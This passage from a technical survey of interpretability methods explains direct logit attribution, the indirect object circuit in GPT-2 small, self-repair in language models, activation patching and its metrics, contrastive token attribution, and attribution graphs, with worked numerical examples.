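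Gema and colleagues also ranked heads by activation patching, which captures indirect effects as well. The two top-ten lists shared only two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. They therefore treat the LOCOS heads as important as a group, without assuming that each one is essential.

### How GPT-2 small chooses between two names

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known study to trace a logit difference back through a model. It examined how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, continues prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object of "gave", so the target token is "Mary" and the contrast token is "John", the subject.

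Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects that were each a single token. Across 100,000 sentences, the mean logit difference was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1. The model preferred the right name in 99.3% of cases, but its mean probability for that name was only 49%. Most of the remaining probability presumably went to words other than the two names, such as "the" or "his". The logit difference leaves those words out, so the study explains how the model picks between two names but not why it produces a name at all.

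The comparison sentences used the same templates with three different names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carl gave a drink to". They keep the grammar but remove the repetition that identifies the answer.

Their main tool, path patching, extends the separation of direct and indirect effects that Vig and colleagues had used. To test whether a given head affects the logits without going through other heads, they proceeded as follows:

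1. Run the model on the original sentence and on the three-name sentence, and save the output of every head in both runs.
2. Run the original sentence again, giving the chosen head its output from the three-name sentence and holding all other heads at their original outputs. The MLPs and the normalisation recalculate as usual.
3. Save the final residual stream from this run, calculate the logits from it, and see how far the logit difference has moved.

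A large fall means the head supported the right name. The result resembles a direct logit attribution, but it compares two prompts, lets the scale change, and includes effects that pass through later MLPs. The procedure can also test how one head influences another. For this, the experimenters save the later head's input instead of the final stream, insert it into one more run of the original sentence, and let everything after it recalculate.

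### From the logits back to the repeated name

Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backwards. Only a few heads, all in the last layers, had a large effect on the logit difference at the final position. Replacing the outputs of three of them made the logit difference fall sharply. These heads, which Wang and colleagues called name movers, gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59, and the more weight they gave a name, the more they added in the direction of that name's logit.

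The copy score measures how reliably a head copies names in general. It is how often a name is among the five highest logits when they are calculated from what the head would add if it put all its attention on that name. All three name movers scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Replacing the outputs of two other heads instead raised the logit difference. These heads also attend to names, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to. Their copy score was 98% with the sign of their output reversed, compared with 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues speculate that these negative name movers make the model less confident, which would reduce the penalty for wrong predictions during training.

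A name mover copies whichever name it attends to, so the choice between Mary and John depends on where it attends. A head's attention depends on how well a query, a vector at the current position, matches vectors at earlier positions. Wang and colleagues used path patching into the name movers' queries to identify four heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0), which they called S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject). These heads attend from the final position to the second "John", and their output makes the name movers attend less to the first "John".

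Tracing back one more step led to the heads that detect the repeated name. Duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first. Induction heads, with the help of previous-token heads, attend from the second "John" to the word after the first "John". In Elhage and colleagues' models, induction heads predicted the next token, but here their output mainly indicates where the repeated name first appeared.

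| Heads | Number | Attend from | Attend to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Word after first "John" | First "John" | Mark the word as following "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Second "John" | First "John" | Signal the repetition and its position |
| Induction | 4 | Second "John" | Word after first "John" | Signal the repetition and its position |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Final position | Second "John" | Turn name movers away from "John" |
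| Name mover | 3 | Final position | "Mary" | Raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Final position | "Mary" | Lower the logit of "Mary" |

Eight backup heads copy the name when the usual name movers are missing. They bring the circuit, meaning the set of parts that together carry out the task, to 26 heads. Wang and colleagues summarise what it does as a three-step rule: find the names in the sentence, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the remaining name.

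### A name to avoid or a place to avoid

To make the model drop the repeated name, the S-inhibition heads might steer the name movers away from the name "John" wherever it appears, or away from the position where that name first appeared. In an ordinary sentence, either method leads to the answer "Mary".

Wang and colleagues separated the information about which name to avoid from the information about position by taking the S-inhibition heads' outputs from altered sentences and inserting them into the original run. Replacing the names with random ones removes the name information, and swapping the first mentions of Mary and John reverses the position information. The table gives the resulting logit difference, where a negative value means the model gives "John" the higher logit.

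| Name to avoid | Position correct | Position reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Position matters more. When the name signal is right and the position signal is wrong, the model picks the wrong name, and when the name signal is wrong and the position signal is right, it still picks the right one. The six values roughly fit the formula

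logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

where each signal counts as 1 if correct and −1 if reversed, and the name signal counts as 0 if random. The position signal seems to depend on the distance between the two mentions of "John" and not on their absolute places, because inserting outputs from sentences with longer openings left the logit difference almost unchanged (3.57 against 3.56).

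The duplicate-token and induction heads supply the position signal. Replacing their outputs with those from sentences with altered positions lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as doing the same to the S-inhibition heads. Using outputs from sentences that repeated a different name in the same place had less than 8% of that effect. So although the rule is stated in terms of names, the model carries it out mostly with information about positions.

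### How complete the circuit is

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit in three ways. In the first test, they kept its 26 heads and replaced the output of every other head with its average over the three-name sentences. The logit difference was 87% of the original. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came even closer to the full model's logit difference.

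For the second test, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and compared the resulting logit differences. The two stayed close when they removed a random selection of heads or a whole class, such as all the name movers. But a search for the most damaging combinations found sets of heads for which the two differed by up to 3.09, almost as much as the original logit difference, so the full model must have ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not explain most of them.

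The third test checked whether every head was needed. For each head, there was a situation in which removing it changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. This is a low threshold, and some heads barely mattered.

They also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model relies on which name is repeated, repeating both names should cause errors. They inserted a short sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the clause in which John gives something away. The mean logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model gave "John" a higher logit than "Mary" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence was about John, the error rate was 0.4%, so the errors were not caused simply by adding a sentence.

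This experiment also helps show which rule the model follows. A grammatical rule, "choose the name that is not the subject of the last clause", predicts "Mary" every time. Dropping every repeated name leaves no name, so that rule favors neither. The model chose "Mary" in about 77% of cases, which fits neither rule well. Wang and colleagues note that the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which does not happen in the sentences they used to find the circuit. They say they do not fully understand these cases.

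The study leaves the MLPs largely unexamined. Removing any single MLP except the first did little harm, but removing all the MLPs after the first left the model unable to do the task, so they evidently contribute something that the 26 heads do not account for. Wang and colleagues also did not explain what makes the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" or what role normalisation plays. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, they again found a small set of heads with direct effects on the logits. Some of these heads did not attend to either name, so the larger model may choose between the names in a more complicated way.

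## Why a part's direct contribution can mislead, 2022 to 2024

With the normalisation scale frozen, direct logit attribution exactly divides the logit difference in one run of a model among the model's parts. But when several groups removed heads and layers between 2022 and 2024, the change in the difference was often very different from the removed part's contribution.

The invented example of 7 against 3 shows how that can happen. The first head contributed +2.2 to a difference of 1.5. Subtracting that contribution leaves −0.7, so one would expect the model to answer 3 without the first head. But the second head runs later and reads a residual stream that includes the first head's output. Suppose that without this output the second head contributes +0.7 instead of −0.9, a rise of 1.6.

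| Part | Ordinary run | First head removed |
|---|---|---|
| First head | +2.2 | 0 |
| Second head | −0.9 | +0.7 |
| MLPs | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Embedding | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Logit difference | +1.5 | +0.9 |

The model still answers 7, at odds of about 2.5 to 1 instead of 4.5 to 1.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) define the two quantities. The total effect of removing a part is the change in the output when everything after that part recalculates, here −0.6. The direct effect is the change when every other part keeps its original output, here −2.2. They also show that, with the scale frozen, a part's direct contribution is the direct effect of setting its output to zero, with the sign reversed. So the +2.2 correctly describes the head's contribution to the 1.5 in this run, but it does not predict how the output would change without the head.

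### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues removed GPT-2 small's three name movers, the heads that contribute most to the right name. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Of the eight backup heads they identified, four already behaved much like name movers in ordinary runs. The other four did different things, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses. The researchers suspected that the backups arose from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so trains it to work without them.

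McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind that was trained without dropout. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one whole attention layer at the final position with that layer's output on other prompts. They tracked the logit of the model's top token relative to the average logit, without using a contrast token.

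For most layers and prompts, removing a layer lowered the top token's logit by less than the layer's direct contribution, although the drop should be at least that large because later layers also lose an input. In one example, replacing the attention output of layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute more. McGrath and colleagues called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLPs often lowered the top token's logit in ordinary runs, and they lowered it less after the removal. The attention and MLP responses were strongest at the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from the MLPs rather than from attention.

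Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from factual prompts to ordinary text and from whole layers to single heads. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In the invented table, self-repair is −0.6 − (−2.2) = 1.6.

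Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, later parts of the model more than made up for the removed head, and the prediction improved. For some heads in Pythia-410M, including one with large direct contributions, the size of the contribution was not clearly related to the effect of removing the head. Reducing every head's contribution by a fixed percentage therefore cannot correct an attribution.

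It is unclear why a model would have this ability, since nobody removes its heads in normal use. Rushing and Nanda discuss the idea that many heads work from a partial answer, so later heads can make a change that an earlier head did not. In support, they found that GPT-2 small's backup heads began copying names when given the residual stream that the name movers usually read. They also list evidence against the idea as a general explanation, including an informal observation that previous-token and induction heads did not seem to have backups.

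### Self-repair from normalisation

Some self-repair involves no later head or MLP at all. The scale S that divides the residual stream before the unembedding is proportional to the stream's length as a vector. If a head's output points the same way as the rest of the stream, removing it shortens the stream. The scale falls to a smaller value S′, and dividing by S′ enlarges everything that remains. For a head with nothing else after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

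change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's contribution

In an invented example, the logit is 15, a head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ = 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution.

Rushing and Nanda examined one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens to which it contributed most. Replacing its output with one from unrelated text reduced the normalisation scale in 91% of cases, and setting the output to zero reduced it every time. Across models and layers, rescaling offset very roughly 30% of a head's direct contribution. In the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, where only the normalisation can change as a result, setting a helpful head's output to zero sometimes raised the correct token's logit.

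The distortion is usually smaller for a comparison of two close candidates. Rescaling multiplies both logits, and therefore their difference, by the same factor. In the invented table, a ratio of 1.02 would turn the −0.7 left by simple subtraction into −0.714. Rescaling alone cannot change which candidate leads, apart from the effect of any constant the model adds after the division, but a later head or MLP can.

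### Heads that lower an expected token

A negative contribution is easy to misread as support for the contrast token. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers in the indirect object circuit. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love", which has already appeared. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the right word, "war", more likely.

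McDougall and colleagues first checked this account against the model's weights. They used a simplified calculation to work out what the head would add if it attended to each token in the vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell most. They then removed everything the head does except copy suppression and ran the model on web text. The reduced head accounted for 76.9% of the original head's direct effect on the model's predictions. Few heads have been explained this completely, though the researchers could not say exactly when the head suppresses a token or by how much.

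In the sentence about Mary and John, this head lowers the logit of "Mary" because the name movers have raised it, not because it has detected evidence for "John". If an experimenter removes the name movers, the head suppresses "Mary" less, which restores part of the lost logit difference. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair in this task.

Backup heads also help make up for removed name movers, but in a different way. When the name movers copy a name, the negative heads attend to that name more and the backup heads attend to it less. Removing the name movers reverses both changes in attention, so the negative heads suppress the name less and the backup heads copy it more. In the invented table, a head that only suppressed could rise from −0.9 to 0 at most, which would leave a difference of 0.2. Reaching +0.7 requires some copying as well.

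### Heads that erase earlier output

A later part can also remove an earlier part's output from the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues had guessed that some parts do this to free space, since the stream is much narrower than the combined outputs of everything that writes to it. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) reports a clear case in GELU-4L, a four-layer model.

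To track how much of a head's output b survives in the residual stream a, they used the ratio

(a · b) / (b · b)

which is 1 when the output is fully present and 0 when it is gone. For one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 until the third layer, where it dropped to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in the third layer were writing in the opposite direction, and together they cancelled a median of 90.7% of the first head's output. Janiak and colleagues then subtracted that output from the information these six heads copy. The ratio now stayed at 0.91, so the six heads had been responding to the first head and did not merely happen to point the other way.

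Direct logit attribution credits the early head with output that the later heads largely remove, and gives the later heads an opposing score. Janiak and colleagues broke down the logit difference between the model's top two tokens at every position in 30 texts. The opposing scores offset about 61% of the early head's contribution on average. A list of the largest contributors would include both the early head and the later heads near the top, even when they have little effect on the choice.

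They also looked for prompts on which the early head would wrongly appear important. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", GELU-4L's logit for "bottom" is 1.07 higher than for "top", and attribution assigns a substantial share of that difference to the early head. When they fed this head unrelated text 300 times, its contribution barely changed, so it could not have been using the sentence about the cupboard. The same replacement strongly changed the contributions of the heads with the highest scores on each of their four test prompts.

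This was one head in one small model, but *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports partial cancellation in larger ones. The paper compares what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer's output tended to point partly opposite to the previous layer's, mostly in the first two-thirds of the model. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Doubling a layer's output made the next layer oppose it more strongly, so the reversal is a response to that output.

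Llama 3.1 8B showed the most reversals on digits, dates and punctuation and the fewest on common words such as "sustainability". This is a problem for studies of how models choose between numbers. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern, so results from GPT-2 small, the usual test case for direct attribution, may understate the problem. But Patrawala and colleagues compared whole output vectors, not their effects on a pair of logits, and their figures do not measure how much of a typical logit difference comes from contributions that cancel.

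### Parts that act only through later parts

A part can also matter a great deal but make no direct contribution. The logits come from the final position, so what a part writes at an earlier position can affect the choice only through an attention head. The duplicate-token heads in the indirect object circuit write at the second "John", so their direct contribution to the choice between Mary and John is exactly zero, although the circuit depends on them.

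In Chinchilla, removing early layers had large total effects, even though these layers had almost no direct effect. In the very last layers, nearly all of the effect was direct, because few later layers remained to be affected. A low direct contribution from an early part is therefore poor evidence that the part is irrelevant.

### Activation patching

To measure effects that pass through later parts, researchers turned to activation patching, which Vig and colleagues had used in an early form. The usual procedure needs two prompts of the same length with different answers, such as "x = 3. x = 7. The value of x is" and "x = 7. x = 3. The value of x is". The original is known as the clean prompt and the altered one as the corrupted prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

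1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its internal values.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but give one part the value it had in the clean run, and let everything after it recalculate.

With LD for the logit difference between the clean answer and the corrupted answer, they measure

recovery = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

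A recovery of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it restored the full clean difference. Suppose the clean prompt gives a difference of 1.5 in favour of 7, the corrupted prompt gives −1.5, and patching one head gives 0.3. Recovery is then (0.3 + 1.5) / (1.5 + 1.5) = 0.6. A part that works against the clean answer has a negative recovery.

The procedure is still standard. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such tools for non-experts, describes the same three runs and notes that researchers repeat them across layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

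Researchers can also patch from the corrupted run into the clean one. This tests whether a part is necessary, while the procedure above tests whether it is enough to restore the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why the results can differ. Suppose that either of two heads can supply the answer alone. Corrupting one in the clean run does nothing, because the other still works, but restoring either in the corrupted run brings the answer back. If the model needs both heads, corrupting either one breaks the answer and restoring just one does nothing. Both tests can miss a backup head that contributes little until others fail, because its clean output contains little to restore. Wang and colleagues found their backup heads only after removing the name movers.

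Patching detects only parts that handle the difference between the two prompts. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the indirect object sentences by changing the second mention of the subject, and patching single heads found only one of the three name movers. When they changed the two names in the opening clause instead, almost every variant of the method found all three.

The type of corruption also affects the result. Some earlier studies added random noise to the embeddings of important words instead of swapping the words. On clean sentences, the name movers gave the right name 0.58 of their attention. With noise, they gave 0.26 to the right name and 0.21 to the wrong one. Restoring the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers, then recovered only 0.49 of the logit difference, compared with 1.04 when a name was swapped. The noise had evidently damaged more than the information about which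 name was repeated. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swaps, which keep the model in states it could reach on normal text. Setting a part's output to zero carries a similar risk, and Heimersheim and Nanda note that zero has no special meaning inside a model.

Self-repair remains a problem with patching. The later parts recalculate in the third run and can compensate, so the result combines a part's own effect with the later parts' response.

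### Choosing a measure

Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring a patch's effect by the logit difference, partly because probabilities can hide parts that work against the right answer. With swapped names, the corrupted run gave the original right name an average probability of 0.03. A harmful part can lower that by at most 0.03, while a helpful part can raise it by up to 0.97. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average, which for a harmful head meant below −0.027. One of the two negative name movers scored −0.022, so they missed it. Using the logit difference, which has no such floor, they detected both.

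The asymmetry also distorts smaller effects. Starting from a probability of 0.03, raising a token's logit by 1 adds 0.048 to its probability, while lowering it by 1 subtracts only 0.019.

The choice of measure can change where a process seems to happen. Under an earlier hypothesis, models look up facts at the last token of the subject, such as the last piece of "The Eiffel Tower". Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL at different tokens of the subject and summed the effects over all layers. The last token had 4.33 times the effect of the middle tokens when they measured probability, but only 1.22 times when they measured logit difference. The hypothesis may still be right, but much of its apparent support in this experiment came from the choice of measure.

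KL divergence compares the model's whole output with that of the clean run:

KL = Σ P(v) × log(P(v) / Q(v))

Here P(v) is the probability of token v in the clean run, Q(v) is its probability in the run being tested, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The result is zero when the two outputs are identical. KL divergence detected both negative name movers, and it also registers parts that raise both names equally, which don't change the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda consider it a good choice for studying the full output. It is too broad for a question about Mary against John, because a patch that only changed the probability of "the" would also increase it.

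Accuracy is too coarse a measure for a first search. Most answers depend on many parts, and measuring accuracy attributes the whole effect to whichever part happens to push the model past the threshold.

In patching, a rise in the logit difference is especially likely to come only from a fall in the contrast token's logit. The corrupted run usually favours that token, so any patch that damages the model can look helpful. Suppose the corrupted prompt gives 7 a logit of 4.5 and 3 a logit of 6.0, and a patch disrupts the model so that both logits are 4.5. The difference rises from −1.5 to 0, a recovery of 0.5 by the formula above, although the logit of 7 has not changed. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several measures each time, since this takes little extra computation, and they trust the logit difference most when the measures disagree.

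### Direct attribution as a first step

Direct attribution remains useful because it takes little compute. One run gives the contribution of every head and MLP, while patching needs a separate run for each part. Patching every head takes 144 runs per pair of prompts in GPT-2 small and 1,600 in Qwen3-14B, and testing individual positions takes more. Faster approximations to patching exist. Heimersheim and Nanda also advise starting with large pieces, such as the whole residual stream at one layer, and then narrowing down.

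Rushing and Nanda partly defend methods that self-repair distorts, because finding a circuit requires knowing which parts matter, not exactly how much. A few parts usually have far larger effects than the rest, so they still stand out when later parts compensate for most of their lost effect. Parts near the cut-off are more likely to be wrongly included or excluded, because self-repair is uneven.

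Direct scores are also most informative for parts with few layers after them. McDougall and colleagues found that most of their suppression head's effect on GPT-2 small's prediction error was direct, so they could explain the head largely by what it adds to the logits. For early heads, Janiak and colleagues recommend checking the score on prompts with different correct answers and pairing it with activation patching.

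Later work has largely kept the method and added such checks. Gema and colleagues rank heads by direct contribution, then disable them to test the ranking. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score other models' answers, reports attribution and patching results for the same parts side by side. It also warns that patching, especially zeroing, can put a model into states it never reaches in normal use. Later work gives less support to the assumption that a head's output stays unchanged in the residual stream, at least outside GPT-2, and to the habit of treating normalisation as a technicality.

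Even a large and well-tested patching effect does not show where the model stores information. *Weight Patching* (2026) distinguishes between the weights that information comes from and the place where it starts to affect the output during a run. A head that restores the answer 7 may only be passing on a result that earlier layers computed.

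## Tracing a preference back to prompt words and learned features, 2022 to 2026

Direct logit attribution stops at the components that write to the final position. Splitting a head's output by source token goes one step further back, to the positions the head reads from. But after a few layers, each position holds information from many words. In "The keys to the cabinet", a late head that reads from the position of "cabinet" may pick up the information that "keys" is plural, because an earlier head has copied it there. Finding which words made the model prefer "are" to "is" therefore requires tracing the logit difference back through every layer.

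### Why this token and not that one

*Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) explained why a text classifier chose one label over a particular alternative. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) applied the idea to language models, which choose among tens of thousands of tokens.

In their main example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary methods usually give the highest score to the prompt's last word, "from". That word calls for a verb ending in "-ing", so it supports "crying" and "walking" just as well. The word that favours "barking" is "dog" when the contrast token is "crying", and "stop" when it is "walking".

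Yin and Neubig adapted three existing scores. Let D be the logit difference between the target and contrast tokens, x the embedding of one prompt token, and g the gradient of D with respect to x, which measures how fast D changes with each entry of x.

- **Gradient norm:** the sum of the absolute values of the entries of g
- **Gradient × input:** g · x
- **Erasure:** D for the full prompt minus D with x set to zero

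The gradient norm is never negative, so it shows that D is sensitive to a word but not which candidate the word favours. Erasure measures a real change in the output but needs a separate run for every token. The gradient scores need only one forward and one backward pass, but they approximate the effect of small changes.

Suppose a model given the prompt "x = 3. x = 7. The value of x is" assigns a logit of 6.0 to 7 and 4.5 to 3. If erasing the 7 from the prompt changes these to 2.0 and 5.0, the difference falls from 1.5 to −3.0, so the contrastive erasure score of the 7 is 4.5. Now suppose erasing "is" lowers both logits by 2, because a number is less likely to come next. The ordinary erasure score of "is" for the answer 7 would be 2, but its contrastive score would be 0.

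Yin and Neubig tested the scores on pairs of sentences in which a grammatical rule determines which word should matter. They ranked the prompt's tokens by score and took the reciprocal of that word's rank, which is 1 for first place and 0.5 for second. The table gives averages for GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Example, with the deciding word in capitals | Gradient × input | Contrastive version | Erasure | Contrastive version | Random order |
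|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KATHERINE can't help herself | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| A SKETCH of lights doesn't | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| THIS upset child | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| lifting THIS mouse | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.44 |

The contrastive versions did better on most of the grammatical rules, especially when the deciding word was far from the choice. The last row is an exception. There the deciding word comes directly before the noun, and ordinary gradient × input tends to favour the last word whatever the question, so its score of 0.98 may have little to do with grammar.

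Ten graduate students in machine learning also guessed which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with gradient × input and 65.6% with its contrastive version. With erasure they were right 63.1% of the time, and with contrastive erasure 64.6%. The contrastive versions added about 1.5 points, a gain at the edge of statistical significance. When GPT-2 had chosen the wrong word, the students' accuracy stayed close to 50% with every method, so the explanations hardly helped them predict its mistakes.

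The scores can also show which choices depend on the same evidence. Yin and Neubig fixed a target such as "he", tried 10,000 contrast tokens, and grouped those that produced similar scores across 500 sentences. One group contained "she", "her", "herself" and "hers". To choose a word's gender, GPT-2 often relied on names and other gendered words in the prompt. When it produced a pronoun of the wrong gender, the misleading influence was often a gender-neutral name or a word of the other gender.

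### Passing the difference back through the layers

Gradient scores do not generally add up to the logit difference. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALTI-Logit, which first splits a logit difference exactly by layer and source position. It then estimates how much of the residual stream at each source position comes from each prompt token.

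In their illustration, the model predicts "time", and the streams at two earlier positions add 10 and 4 to its logit. The word "upon" makes up half of the first stream and a quarter of the second, so it receives a score of 10 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/4 = 6. For a choice between two tokens, one calculates the prompt word's score for each token and subtracts the second score from the first.

Ferrando and colleagues applied this to GPT-2 small's choice of "has" over "have" in a sentence whose main noun was "report". ALTI-Logit attributed the choice to "report", while the gradient and erasure scores did not and were inconsistent with one another. Across several models, ALTI-Logit was especially good at finding subjects far from their verbs. GPT-2 XL was more likely to prefer the ungrammatical word when the deciding word contributed little.

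The mixing proportions are the weak point because they measure how much of a stream comes from a word, regardless of what the later head uses. "Upon" could make up half of a stream yet supply none of the information that favours "time". ALTI-Logit also assigns each MLP's contribution to the MLP itself instead of tracing it to the prompt.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also traces back through the MLPs. It starts with the logit difference at the output and divides it, layer by layer, in proportion to each input's contribution. If a neuron's input of 3 is the sum of 4 and −1, and the neuron has received a relevance of 1.5, the two sources receive 2.0 and −0.5. Early versions for transformers treated attention weights as constants. A variant called AttnLRP splits relevance equally between an attention weight and the information it multiplies, so some relevance can reach the words that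 determined where a head attended. Researchers have since applied AttnLRP to failures on benchmarks.

In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) compared these methods on 29,000 subject-verb agreement problems. They used each method to explain the logit difference between the two verb forms and measured how highly the method ranked the subject, again by average reciprocal rank.

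| Method | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| LRP with constant attention | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| AttnLRP | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Random order | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

ALTI-Logit did best on GPT-2 and AttnLRP did best on Llama, and Arras and colleagues could not explain why. They also found that the earlier benchmark for ALTI-Logit wrongly treated the first subject in a sentence as the right answer even when the verb belonged to a different subject. Correcting this raised the method's score on GPT-2 small from about 0.60 to 0.81.

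These tests assume that a model that picks the right verb does so by using the subject. If the model instead relied on a nearby noun that happened to agree with the verb, a method that correctly credited that noun would lose points. The scores therefore measure how well a method's results match the rules of grammar, which is only indirect evidence of what influenced the model.

### Attribution graphs

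Scores for prompt words also leave out the model's intermediate steps. If "Dallas" and "capital" both receive credit for the answer "Austin", the model may have worked out the state first or memorised the association. *Circuit Tracing* (2025), by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, introduced attribution graphs to show such steps.

Neurons make poor units for these graphs because a typical neuron responds to many unrelated concepts. Ameisen and colleagues instead trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs. Its units, called features, often correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or the names of sports. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Training rewards a close match to the real MLP outputs and penalises using many features at once, so only about a hundred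 out of millions are active at each token position.

To build a graph for one prompt, the researchers proceed as follows:

1. Run the original model and record its attention weights, normalisation scales and MLP outputs.
2. Replace the MLPs with the transcoder's features. Wherever the features fail to reproduce an MLP's output, add the missing amount as an error node.
3. Freeze the attention weights and normalisation scales at their recorded values.
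4. Create nodes for the prompt tokens, active features, errors and likeliest next tokens, and calculate the edges between them.
5. Prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.
6. Label the remaining features, group similar ones by hand, and test the resulting account on the original model.

An edge measures the direct effect of one node on another:

edge from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

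The weight of the edge from s to t is the sum over all paths between them that run through the residual stream and the frozen heads without passing through another feature. Apart from constants, the weights of the edges into a feature add up to the input that determines whether it becomes active. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so tracing stops at them.

With the error nodes included, the replacement gives exactly the same logits as the original model by construction, so the match is no evidence that the two work in the same way. Without the error nodes, the replacement using the largest transcoder for an 18-layer model gave the same top token as the original on only 50% of test prompts, although the test excluded prompts on which the model was very confident.

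Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes while reducing the share of behaviour explained by 20%. The pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so the simple diagrams in published work also depend on how researchers label and group nodes.

A graph has a separate node for each candidate token. Since its edges are additive, one can subtract the edges into the contrast token from those into the target token to help explain the choice between them. For example, in the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", features for "sport" raise the logits of basketball, football and other sports, so they explain why the model names a sport. Features linked to Michael Jordan lead to others about basketball, which raise the logit of "basketball" and lower that of "football". This second path explains much more of the choice between the two.

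### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin".

In the graph, "Dallas" led to features for Texas. These, together with features that promote naming a capital, led to features that raise the logit of "Austin". A shortcut from "Dallas" also bypassed the Texas step, so the model seemed to combine two-step reasoning with a more direct association.

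To check the path, the researchers suppressed groups of features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely changed the features for naming a capital, and the model answered with other state capitals. When the researchers suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

A more demanding test replaced the intermediate step. The researchers swapped the Texas features in the original run for the California features from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and the model answered "Sacramento". We would expect this if the model finds the state and then gives its capital, but not if it had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. Replacing Texas with places that are not US states sometimes required a stronger intervention.

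The checks on intermediate features are weaker evidence than they look, because Lindsey and colleagues hold features at chosen values up to a certain layer, so effects before that layer match the graph automatically. They therefore rely most on changes in the model's answer. They also say that the method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples come from these successes.

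Outside researchers can now draw such graphs for other models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library for popular open-weight models, and PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page describes how users can also test a graph by setting features to chosen values. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath discuss the results in an overview of replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations.

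### Explaining where a head attends

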